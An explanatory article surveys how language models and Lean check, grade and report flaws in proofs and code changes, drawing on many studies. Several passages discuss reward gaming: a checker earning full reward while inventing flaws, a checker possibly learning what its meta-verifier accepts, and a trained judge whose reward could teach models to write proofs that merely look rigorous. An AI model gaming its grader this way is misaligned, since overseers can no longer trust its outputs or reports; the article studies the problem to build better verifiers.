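Huang and Yang didn't measure the checker's accuracy. Their impression is that it seldom misses critical errors but sometimes reports gaps that no mathematician would call gaps. MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, ran the whole procedure on a 2025 contest for university students. The procedure scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its own. Not all of this gain comes from the checker, because the procedure also gives the model far more computation and several chances to revise.

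### Why a checker might invent flaws

Huang and Yang used existing models with a careful prompt. A model can also be trained to check proofs, and then the reward determines how far anyone can trust its list. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a checker that summarises a proof's flaws and then gives a score. A rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or severe gap gets 0. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs on the same scale. As long as the checker kept to the required format, it earned

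reward = 1 − |checker's score − experts' score|

This formula doesn't include the reported flaws. A checker that gave the proof above the correct score of 0 because of an imaginary mistake in step 5 would earn the full reward.

The remedy is meta-verification, a second check that asks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The training has four stages:

1. Train a first checker on the experts' scores, as above.
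2. Have mathematicians score its reports. A report gets 0 if all the flaws in it are false and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all of them are real, the wording is accurate and the score fits.
3. Train a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores.
4. Train the checker further, with its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the report.

The table shows the ideal rewards for different reports on a proof that deserves 0.

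| Report | Old reward | Meta-verifier's score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a real fatal error, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a real fatal error and an imaginary one, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an imaginary error, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which are to judge only the flaws in the report and ignore any it missed. Meta-verification therefore pushes the checker towards precision, and only the score pushes it to find flaws. If a proof has three fatal errors, a checker that names one gets the same reward as a checker that names all three. This is enough for a reliable verdict, but it gives the checker little incentive to write a full list.

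The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier produced both these quality ratings and the training reward, so some of the gain may come from the checker learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians' ratings of reports from before and after training would be stronger evidence.

Shao and colleagues also used the two models to label new proofs without experts. The checker analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and a majority of the assessments must confirm it. The proof then receives the lowest score that any analysis gave, however many others approved it, provided that enough of the analyses with that score are confirmed. If no flaw is confirmed, the proof receives 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown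 away. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely.

### Repeating the check

Suppose a checker has a 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw each time it reads a proof. Over five independent readings, a majority will notice it only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single reading. But at least one reading will notice it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) therefore rejects a proof if any one check finds an error. In the paper's tests, majority voting had almost no effect on accuracy, while adding more checks under this pessimistic rule kept improving it.

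The rule multiplies false alarms in the same way. Suppose the checker also flags a sound proof as flawed 2% of the time. The table assumes that the readings are independent and that half the proofs in the batch are flawed.

| Readings | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | Precision of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| 5 | 92% | 10% | 91% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 22% | 82% |
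| 64 | almost 100% | 73% | 58% |

After 12 readings there is almost nothing left to catch, and further readings mainly add rejections of sound work. Real readings overlap more than this calculation assumes, as Dong found with code, so the rejection rates for flawed and sound work should both rise more slowly.

In their most compute-intensive search, Shao and colleagues stopped only when a proof had passed 64 checks. They could be this strict because they kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, so they could tolerate losing a sound proof. Such a search also favours proofs whose errors the checker can't detect. Mathematicians graded the final proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

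#### Halving the proof

Reading a whole proof 12 times is expensive, so Huang and colleagues developed a cheaper version that looks at smaller and smaller pieces:

1. Check the whole proof.
2. If it passes, divide it in half and check each half. The model still sees the whole proof but looks for errors only in its own half.
3. If both halves pass, divide them again and check the quarters, and so on.
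4. Reject the proof as soon as a round finds an error.

With n rounds, this takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 checks, or seven for three rounds. A proof with an obvious error takes only one check to reject, while a sound proof takes all seven, so nearly all the savings come from flawed work, as with first-error reports.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
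| GPT-5 mini | one check | 0.78 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5 mini | three rounds of halving | 0.85 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one check | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 checks of the whole proof | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | three rounds of halving | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

For GPT-5 mini, halving gave most of the benefit of 12 full checks at a fifth of the price. For the weaker Qwen model, it was cheaper and slightly more accurate than 12 full checks. Halving raised balanced F1, but most models accepted slightly fewer sound proofs than with a single check, and the drop tended to be larger for weaker models.

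Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a model had rejected a proof that human graders had given full marks, and some of those rejections were deserved.

| Model | Critical error the graders had missed | Minor flaw | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Only 2 of GPT-5's 20 objections were baseless, compared with 13 of Qwen's 15. The samples are small, and the researchers were classifying objections to their own method's results, but the difference is large. The pessimistic rule seems much safer with a strong checker. Under the prompt's rules, a proof whose only faults are small and easy to fix should pass, so when GPT-5 rejected a proof for minor flaws, the flaws were real but the verdict was wrong.

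Twelve readings can still give an author a report that lists only one flaw, because the prompt calls for only the most harmful error and the basic method returns the first negative report it receives.

### Sorting the flaws before the verdict

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* puts a separate stage between the list and the verdict. A model first rewrites the proof as small blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks every block on the assumption that the results the block cites are correct, which is the carried-forward rule again. The checker puts each flaw into one of three classes:

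- a genuine gap, which would take a substantial new argument to close
- an acceptable omission, where the proof skips routine work
- an error that a small local repair would fix.

Another model call, the calibrator, compares these flaws with the original proof. It discards any that the rewriting introduced, adds any that the block checks missed, and gives a verdict as strict as the user wants. For example, an author about to publish might want to hear about every ambiguity, while someone screening many proofs would not.

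This stage was essential. When the researchers told the calibrator to treat every reported flaw as genuine, the results on Hard2Verify were worse than when they simply asked the model to grade each step of the original proof. Checking small blocks carefully evidently produces many objections that shouldn't count against the proof.

The researchers then ran the whole procedure up to eight times and kept every flaw that any pass found. Extra passes can only add flaws to the list, so recall never falls, but precision tends to fall. On Hard2Verify, eight passes of the block method found around 90% of the wrong steps. Eight passes of direct grading found about as many, but the block method had 28% fewer false flags per proof.

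Research papers were much harder. The test set contained 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Even with eight passes, the checker missed roughly 40% of the errors and raised several other objections per paper, some of which may have been right.

A smaller test used 16 attempts at research problems in which referees had found 24 errors. One pass of the block method found 66% of them with a precision of 77%, and further passes raised recall to 71%, a gain of about one error. One pass of direct grading found 54% with a precision of 76%, and further passes added almost nothing. Repetition helps only with flaws that the checker sometimes notices, so on hard material a better way of reading may help more than another pass.

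### When can a rejection be overruled?

If one objection is enough to reject a proof, a good proof can be rejected over a pedantic complaint. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) added a filter to address this. Their system rewrites an answer as a series of small changes, each justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges are told to look for errors in each change. When a judge rejects a change, the filter determines whether the objection is substantive or pedantic.

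The judge must first list every issue it can find as a separate numbered point. The filter overrules the rejection only if every point on the list is pedantic. To see why, suppose a solution goes from (x − 1)(x + 1) = 3(x − 1) to x + 1 = 3. A judge might have two complaints:

1. The solution doesn't mention that it has divided both sides by x − 1.
2. If x = 1, this is a division by zero, and the solution x = 1 is lost.

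A judge that stopped after the first objection would have rejected the step for a cosmetic reason. The filter would have overruled it, and the real error would have gone through. One valid objection is enough to reject a step, but the filter needs all the objections to overrule the rejection, because doing so clears the step. A first-error report is therefore enough only when the rejection is final.

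The safeguard works only if the judge lists everything, which a prompt can request but not guarantee. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that the filter may overrule a substantive objection, and they do not report testing it separately. When a standard convention would resolve an objection, a second mechanism adds that convention to the proof as an explicit assumption, so readers can see what the approval depends on.

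In a test on 185 very hard questions, the complete system certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The system was still strict despite the filter. The model that proposed the answers was right on 155 questions, but the system certified only 97 of those. Some of the other 58 may have had bad reasoning behind a right answer, or reasoning that the system couldn't rewrite in its format.

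Judges that gave each whole answer a confidence score were about as precise as the step-by-step system when both certified the same number of answers. But on 95 proofs with planted errors, the step-by-step system caught 90, while a judge that read each proof as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step system caught 29 of 32 and the other judge caught 20.

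### Errors and placeholders in Lean

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid most of these difficulties. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks every inference. The result is the same on every run, so one run without errors is enough to accept the proof.

Lean checks the theorems in a file in order and continues after an error, so a failed run still produces a list of errors. If a theorem's proof fails, Lean reports the error and usually lets later theorems use the result anyway. Inside a proof, the author can put separate cases in separate blocks. When a command fails in one block, Lean skips the rest of that block and continues with the next, much as Huang and Yang's checker does after a critical error.

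Lean also has a similar rule for gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then issues a warning, treats the claim as proved and checks whatever depends on it. In the proof about n³ + 5n, the author could put "sorry" at step 4 and have Lean confirm that step 5 follows.

The warning appears only on the theorem that contains the placeholder. Another theorem that relies on it can show no warning even though it has not been fully proved. To get a verdict on the main result, a reader must use Lean to list all the axioms it depends on, which will reveal a placeholder anywhere in the chain.

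Lean also doesn't rate the severity of its errors. An error means the text at that point doesn't prove the claim, but the claim may still be true. A failed attempt to prove the false step 2 and a clumsy attempt to prove the true step 4 would both produce errors, and someone would still have to work out which one threatens the theorem. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question either. Saldivar and Slivinski warn that it may flawlessly prove the wrong theorem, so a person or a model still has to check the translation.

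## When is an overall grade enough?

Lean's verdict on a formal proof is the same on every run. Grades from people and language models are less dependable, and they come in three main forms:

- A verdict is pass or fail.
- An impressionistic score is a number that the grader chooses after reading the whole work, perhaps with a short description of what each number means.
- A marking-scheme score is a sum. Someone decides in advance what each part of the answer is worth, and the grader adds up the marks earned.

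The verdict on the pen-shop answer is "wrong", and a grader scoring by overall impression might give it 5 out of 10. With one mark per step, it gets 2 out of 4 if the grader carries errors forward, and 1 out of 4 if step 4 loses its mark for using wrong numbers.

How accurate a grade needs to be depends on its use. Picking the best of several answers only requires ranking them correctly, so a grader that adds two points to every answer does no harm. The same grader would be dangerous for a release decision, such as publishing a proof or merging a code change, because it would let bad work pass the threshold. A reward for training a model has to rank the model's attempts correctly and keep doing so as training continues, since the model will learn whatever earns high grades.

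### What a marking scheme adds

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a grader needs to know. The team collected 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from a reference solution. One scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, and 2 points each for a counting argument, a deduction from it and a final lemma. It limits the total to 5 if the lemma is flawed. The experts used the schemes as guides and gave credit for valid alternative methods.

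The table shows how closely OpenAI's o3 model matched the experts. A positive bias means that it was too generous.

| What o3 saw besides the problem and proof | Average error, in points | Bias | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

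Their final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median score. This reduces the average error to 0.93 and puts 77.7% of scores within one point. Two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Graders agree partly because they share a grading scheme. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes with the same prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, although the new schemes were presumably about as good as the old ones. A score out of 7 is therefore hard to interpret without the scheme used to assign it.

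A reference solution and grading scheme help most with bad proofs. Without them, o3 overgraded proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one proof 7 points and called it essentially correct. After seeing both documents, it gave the same proof 1 point because a key inequality failed.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model graded proofs in a single call without a reference solution, it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well but almost never gave a score below 3. On competition solutions from the MathArena website, its average error was 2.32 points, while giving every solution the average grade would have produced an error of 1.87.

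Their remedy has five steps:

1. Group the known solutions to the problem by method.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break that reference solution into its main ideas.
4. Divide 7 points among those ideas.
5. Compare the proof with the reference solution, note errors and contradictions, and award the points.

The best versions had an average error of about 1.3. Adding a matching reference solution without a marking scheme barely helped on this set, with an error of 2.27, though it helped more on a second set of problems. Averaging repeated single-call grades didn't produce a similar gain. A grader probably needs more help to assign partial credit than to give a verdict, because one fatal error settles the verdict. Partial credit depends on how far the argument is from a complete proof, which is hard to judge without knowing a proof that uses the same approach.

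Listing errors before choosing a score didn't always make the score more accurate. Ma and colleagues had models first give a verdict and name the key errors, then use that report to choose a score. The average scoring error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 for o4-mini, a smaller model, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3.

### How marking schemes go wrong

ProofGrader graded 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. The grades that were too high often went to proofs that followed the outline of the scheme or used sophisticated methods but relied on a false claim. ProofGrader also sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing justification.

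The harsh grades had three main causes. ProofGrader penalised false starts that the author had abandoned for a correct proof. It also penalised missing reasons for trivial steps, or discounted everything after a small slip such as a mislabelled point. Finally, it sometimes penalised one flaw twice. Suppose a scheme gives 2 points for a lemma and deducts 2 for a major error. If the lemma is false and the rest is sound, the proof should probably get 5. A grader that withholds the lemma's points and also makes the deduction for the same mistake gives it 3. In one real case, a proof analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression, and it lost nearly all its points for that single error.

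A grader can also make the opposite mistake and penalise a fatal flaw only once, when the proof should lose most of its marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, studied this with 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions, picked a target grade for each, and added errors that would lower it to that grade. Errors in fundamental steps lost more marks because later parts of the proof depended on those steps.

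Two experts independently graded all 48 solutions. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. This statistic is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance, with each disagreement weighted by the square of the gap between the two grades.

Kappa can be low even when graders nearly always agree. Suppose two graders give only 0 or 7, and each gives 7 to 5 of 100 proofs, including 2 that both give 7. They disagree on 6 proofs, but they would disagree on only 9.5 by chance, so kappa is 1 − 6/9.5 = 0.37. If each had given 7 to half the proofs, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 1 − 6/50 = 0.88. Many competition datasets consist mostly of zeros, so a kappa from one is hard to compare with a kappa from another.

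None of the models that Ospanov and colleagues tested with ordinary prompts reached a kappa of 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme. Without those documents, the best reached 0.53. But three of the weaker graders had a higher kappa without them than with them.

| Grader | Kappa without scheme or solution | Kappa with both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 |
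| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The case studies suggest that this happens because awarding marks item by item splits one judgement about the proof into several, none of which accounts for a flaw's effect on the whole. One solution defined a graph incorrectly at the start, and everything after that depended on it. The experts gave it 0. Without the scheme, GPT-5 Mini identified the fatal flaw and gave an average of 0.75 over 16 attempts. With the scheme, it withheld the marks for defining the graph but gave marks for the next two items, even while flagging that they relied on the faulty definition. Its average rose to 5.62.

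One of Ospanov and colleagues' examples contradicts their claim that larger models don't have this problem. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, penalised a similar foundational error in another solution to the same problem but gave full marks for the two later items. Its grades for that solution averaged 5.25, while the experts had given it 0. Strong and weak graders probably differ only in degree.

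These graders were in effect applying the carried-forward rule. The rule doesn't suit a proof whose later steps are about the wrong object, so a marking scheme has to specify which errors cancel the marks for later steps.

Taking a majority vote of Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts didn't remove its generous grading, because the attempts mostly agreed. Ospanov and colleagues instead had the model write the best defence it could of each grade from 0 to 7, then judge the defences repeatedly, concentrating on the promising ones. Kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and the average bias fell from +1.38 to +0.34. Some of the improvement may come from a tie-breaking rule that favours the lower grade.

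### Grading a code change

Programmers can run tests to get a pass or fail verdict on a change without anyone having to read the code. But incomplete tests let wrong code pass, and overly specific tests can fail good code, for example because an error message is worded differently. Tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. For the original version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and a marking scheme for each. They divided the criteria into blockers, such as correct behaviour or staying within the scope of the task, and non-blockers, such as style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total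 weight of the criteria it meets.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 50, scope 20, readability 20 and type safety 10, with correctness and scope as blockers. A change that fails only readability scores 80. A change that fails only scope would also earn 80 points from the other criteria, but it scores 0 because scope is a blocker. This rule prevents the mistake GPT-5 Mini made with the faulty graph, because credit for minor qualities can't outweigh a fatal flaw.

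Some of the checks are programs. One runs the model's tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they aren't testing the fault. Others need a language model to read the code. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was right, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function could send the two parts of the warning to different places.

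In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also combines hidden tests with a maintainer's marking scheme.

These grades take little effort to produce once the grading scheme is ready, but preparing the scheme takes a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including time trying to cheat their own schemes and to write valid solutions that the schemes would wrongly reject. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark, which reuses the scheme for every model, but hardly anyone could spend that long on an ordinary code change.

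### Can a grade be right for the wrong reasons?

The main objection to overall grades is that a correct grade doesn't show that the grader understood the work. Earlier sections described checkers that rejected flawed solutions but blamed the wrong step. A grader may even be able to grade correctly without looking at the argument.

A separate group at NVIDIA (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple grading rule in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. The rule calls a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle. Otherwise, it calls the proof right if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and wrong if it doesn't. It graded 65.1% of the proofs in a public test set correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the strongest of them often separated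 sections with hyphens. A test that also required the location of the error would have exposed the rule.

The case for overall grades is that they take less work to produce, are easier to agree on and are good enough for choosing between answers. The first claim is usually true, as the comparison of single-call grades with block-by-block checks showed. Agreement depends on the kind of grade. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement on pass-or-fail grades of competition proofs, compared with 58% exact agreement on their own scale from 0 to 7. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators agreed on the exact location of the first error only 43% of the time. These studies used different material, but a pass-or-fail verdict seems much easier to agree on than a detailed score or the location of an error.

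#### Choosing the best answer

Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored them all. Model graders then each picked the proof they rated highest for each problem. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points, while those of a model that gave only pass-or-fail verdicts averaged 2.48. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap between the two graders to ties, since a pass-or-fail verdict can't separate an adequate proof from an excellent one.

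Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated the comparison with two other models on the same problems and on 60 more. They averaged 32 judgements per proof and found no consistent advantage for scores over verdicts. Averaging probably removed most of the ties, because a proof that passes 28 of 32 checks ranks above one that passes 19. Scores still did better when the researchers measured success in points, but not when they counted how often the chosen proof was correct. Only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof among the 16 candidates, so on the others the scores could only help find the least flawed proof. That helps someone choose a draft to revise but doesn't give them a finished proof.

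An overall grade can be better for selecting solutions if the grader is trained on step labels. Lightman and colleagues compared a reward model trained on step labels with one trained on whole-solution grades, each choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per competition problem. The step-trained model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, and the other model for 72.4%. Their training data differed, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller simulation that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions. Both models reduced each solution to a single number, so the experiment supports training a grader on steps but not necessarily giving the user a report on every step.

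Judging each step separately doesn't always improve accuracy. When the NVIDIA group had a model judge every step and accepted a proof only if every step passed, the accepted proofs were more often correct, but the method rejected so many good proofs that overall accuracy fell. Ospanov and colleagues also used reward models to choose among 16 gradings of the same proof. Across four graders, the average kappa was 0.37 with whole-answer reward models and 0.38 with step-by-step ones, compared with 0.39 for a single grading. These reward models weren't designed to judge gradings, so the result is weak evidence about how well they would choose among proofs.

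#### Training on grades

For training, whether an overall grade is enough depends on whether the goal is right answers or sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained models on grade-school problems with feedback on either the final answer or the steps. Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, but rewarding final answers directly left more bad reasoning behind the right ones. Fixing that took either feedback on steps or a learned reward model. The reward model could be trained on final answers alone, because its scores still tracked the correctness of the steps fairly well. Jia and colleagues later relied on a similar link between grades and steps. So whole-answer labels can be enough for training if a model learns to generalise from them.

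There is less reason to trust an overall grade on harder proofs. The NVIDIA group trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge proofs, rewarding it only when its verdict matched the human one. On a separate set of competition proofs, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. On problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions tested had the right answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. The group suspects that the judge had mainly learned to recognise poor style, such as missing justifications. A model trained to score well with such a judge might learn to write proofs that look rigorous without being correct.

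#### Deciding whether to release the work

Deciding whether to release work is the hardest use of a grade, particularly when correct work is rare. The NVIDIA group had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed 7, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution or taking a majority of five votes didn't solve the problem.

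If 2 of 100 proofs were correct and a grader with the same error rate accepted both, it would also accept about 14 wrong ones, so only one in eight accepted proofs would be correct. A mathematician could still skip the 84 rejected proofs, but she would have to check the other 16 herself.

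## Which report best helps the author fix the work?

A grade can tell an author that her work needs repair, and a more detailed report can also reduce the number of times she has to resubmit it. With first-error reports, the pen-shop answer needs three checks: one to find the mistake in step 2, one to find the mistake in step 3, and one to confirm that no errors remain. With a full list, she learns of both mistakes at once, and the corrected answer passes the second check. An answer with m independent flaws needs m rounds of repair and m + 1 checks with first-error reports, but one round and two checks with a complete list.

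The extra checks don't have to mean extra reading. If each check resumes at the step the author has just repaired, the three checks cover steps 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, for six step readings in total. The checker who writes a list reads all four steps and then rereads steps 2, 3 and 4, for seven. First-error reports mainly add waiting, as compilers that stop at the first error do.

If the checker reports only whether the work is right or wrong, the number of rounds of revision depends on how well the author can find her own mistakes. If her revenue and cost figures are both wrong and she corrects only the revenue, the next verdict is still "wrong", and she can't tell whether she has made any progress.

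### When repairs go wrong

The arithmetic changes if flaws affect each other or repairs fail. The table gives averages for work with five flaws.

| Assumption | First-error reports | Complete lists |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws are independent and every repair works | 5 repairs, 6 checks | 1 round of repairs, 2 checks |
| Fixing the first flaw removes each of the others with a 75% chance | 2 repairs, 3 checks | 1 round of repairs, 2 checks |
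| Each repair has a 20% chance of adding a new flaw | 6.25 repairs, 7.25 checks | 1.9 rounds of repairs, 2.9 checks |

Fixing the first error can remove later flaws, either because they resulted from it or because the author rewrites everything after it, as language models often do. In the second row, the first repair would have removed three of the five listed flaws. The list still saves a round, but the author may waste time on those three.

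In the third row, each repair has a chance r of adding a new flaw, so each original flaw starts a chain of repairs. Fixing m original flaws then takes m / (1 − r) repairs on average. With first-error reports, the author makes one repair per round, so this is also the average number of rounds. With full lists, the author can work on all the chains at once, so the number of rounds is the length of the longest chain, which on average is the sum of 1 − (1 − rᵏ)ᵐ over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

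Models can make their work worse when they revise it. *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of judgement in scientific projects, had models review their own answers twice without telling them whether the answers were right. The accuracy of one model, Terra, rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.7% after the second. In one case, Claude Opus corrected a wrong decision on its first review, then returned to the wrong decision on its second because of a premise that the project's code contradicted.

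False entries on a list can do similar damage. Suppose the checker also wrongly reports that step 1 of the pen-shop answer should come to 98 pens. An author who trusts the whole list gets a revenue of 196 dollars and a profit of 116 dollars.

How much false entries in a list of flaws matter depends on whether the work has to be perfect. Suppose a list has six real entries and four false ones, the author acts on all ten, and each false entry has a 25% chance of leading to a harmful edit. She removes six flaws and adds one on average, so the work improves. But the chance that none of the false entries does harm is only 0.75⁴ = 32%, so a proof repaired from such a list would contain a new error about two thirds of the time.

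A checker can warn the author by giving the probability that each entry is a real flaw. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a similar method to repair long conversations, estimating the probability that each update to the user's request is invalid and starting with the most suspect one. Several updates may be invalid, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Their sum is the expected number of invalid updates. If a checker gave steps 1, 2 and 3 of the pen-shop answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, the author would start with step 2 and expect to find about 1.7 flaws.

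### Is a location enough?

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated the ability to find a mistake from the ability to fix it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and closing brackets. People marked the first mistake in the solutions to four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. The researchers then used these locations to repair the solutions:

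1. Keep the steps before the first mistake and delete the rest.
2. Ask PaLM 2 to write the next step again, with some randomness, until it produces something different or has tried eight times.
3. Let it finish the solution from there.

The location only determined where the program cut the text. PaLM 2 never received an explanation, or even a message that something was wrong. For comparison, the researchers also cut the solutions at random places.

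| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
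| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

The error's true location helped on every task, but on most tasks a random location gave about half the benefit. Part of the gain therefore came from having a second try, or from cutting the work at the right place by luck.

Some right answers contained a mistake that hadn't affected the result, so repairing them could make them wrong. At these rates, repairing every solution with a marked mistake would do more harm than good if more than about 87% of a model's answers for the swapped objects were already right. That figure is rough because the researchers had only 45 right answers for most tasks.

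They also simulated less reliable checkers by replacing some of the true locations with false ones. For most tasks, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once the checker's accuracy reached 60% to 70%. The threshold isn't sharp, since this happened even with random locations on three of the five tasks. The net effect also depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

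GPT-4, the best checker in the study, located the mistake correctly only 52.9% of the time. The researchers concluded that finding mistakes was the bottleneck. They also trained a smaller model on four of the five tasks and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each task. It did better than PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

The first half of that paper's title is now largely out of date. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the location test with models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o3 scored between 64.3% and 92.0% on the five tasks, compared with 17.1% to 62.3% for GPT-4. But the tasks are easy by current standards. On the hard physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, models identified the exact step only 26% to 42% of the time, depending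 on what information they had about the answer.

Newer models can also recover from some mistakes without any report. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues planted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in models' reasoning about grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer.

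The models seldom recovered from their own mistakes. In the published figures for four models and two sets of problems, when a model's unaltered reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right at most 11% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since models make natural mistakes mostly on problems they find hard, while the researchers planted errors in easy and hard problems alike. Still, recovery from planted errors is a poor guide to how much help an author needs with her own errors.

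### Comparing a verdict, a location and an explanation

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of feedback. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to three attempts to correct each of its wrong solutions to MATH500 problems. They told it either only that its answer was wrong, or also which parts of the solution were suspect. A trained detector marked those parts, except in one version, where stronger models marked them and their labels were treated as correct.

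| Feedback | Corrected on the first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| "Your answer is wrong" | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs marked | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect phrases marked | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| True error phrases marked | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Precise locations helped most on the first attempt, but after three attempts the bare verdict helped nearly as much. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 236 solutions. If that was the sample size, the first and last rows differ by only eight solutions after three attempts. The marks could cover several errors, so they were closer to a full list than to a first-error report.

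Even when given the true error locations, the model failed to correct about 80% of its solutions. It probably couldn't solve many of these problems, and marking a line as wrong doesn't show how to fix it.

For code, a failed test can be more informative than a reviewer's opinion. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write and review solutions to 15 hard programming tasks. The number of solved tasks rose from 10 to 13 with feedback from reading the code, from 11 to 13 when the output of a style and error checker was added, and from 11 to 14 when test results were added instead. A difference of one task in a single run means little, but the model used only about 2,600 tokens per task with test results, compared with about 7,100 with the other two kinds of feedback.

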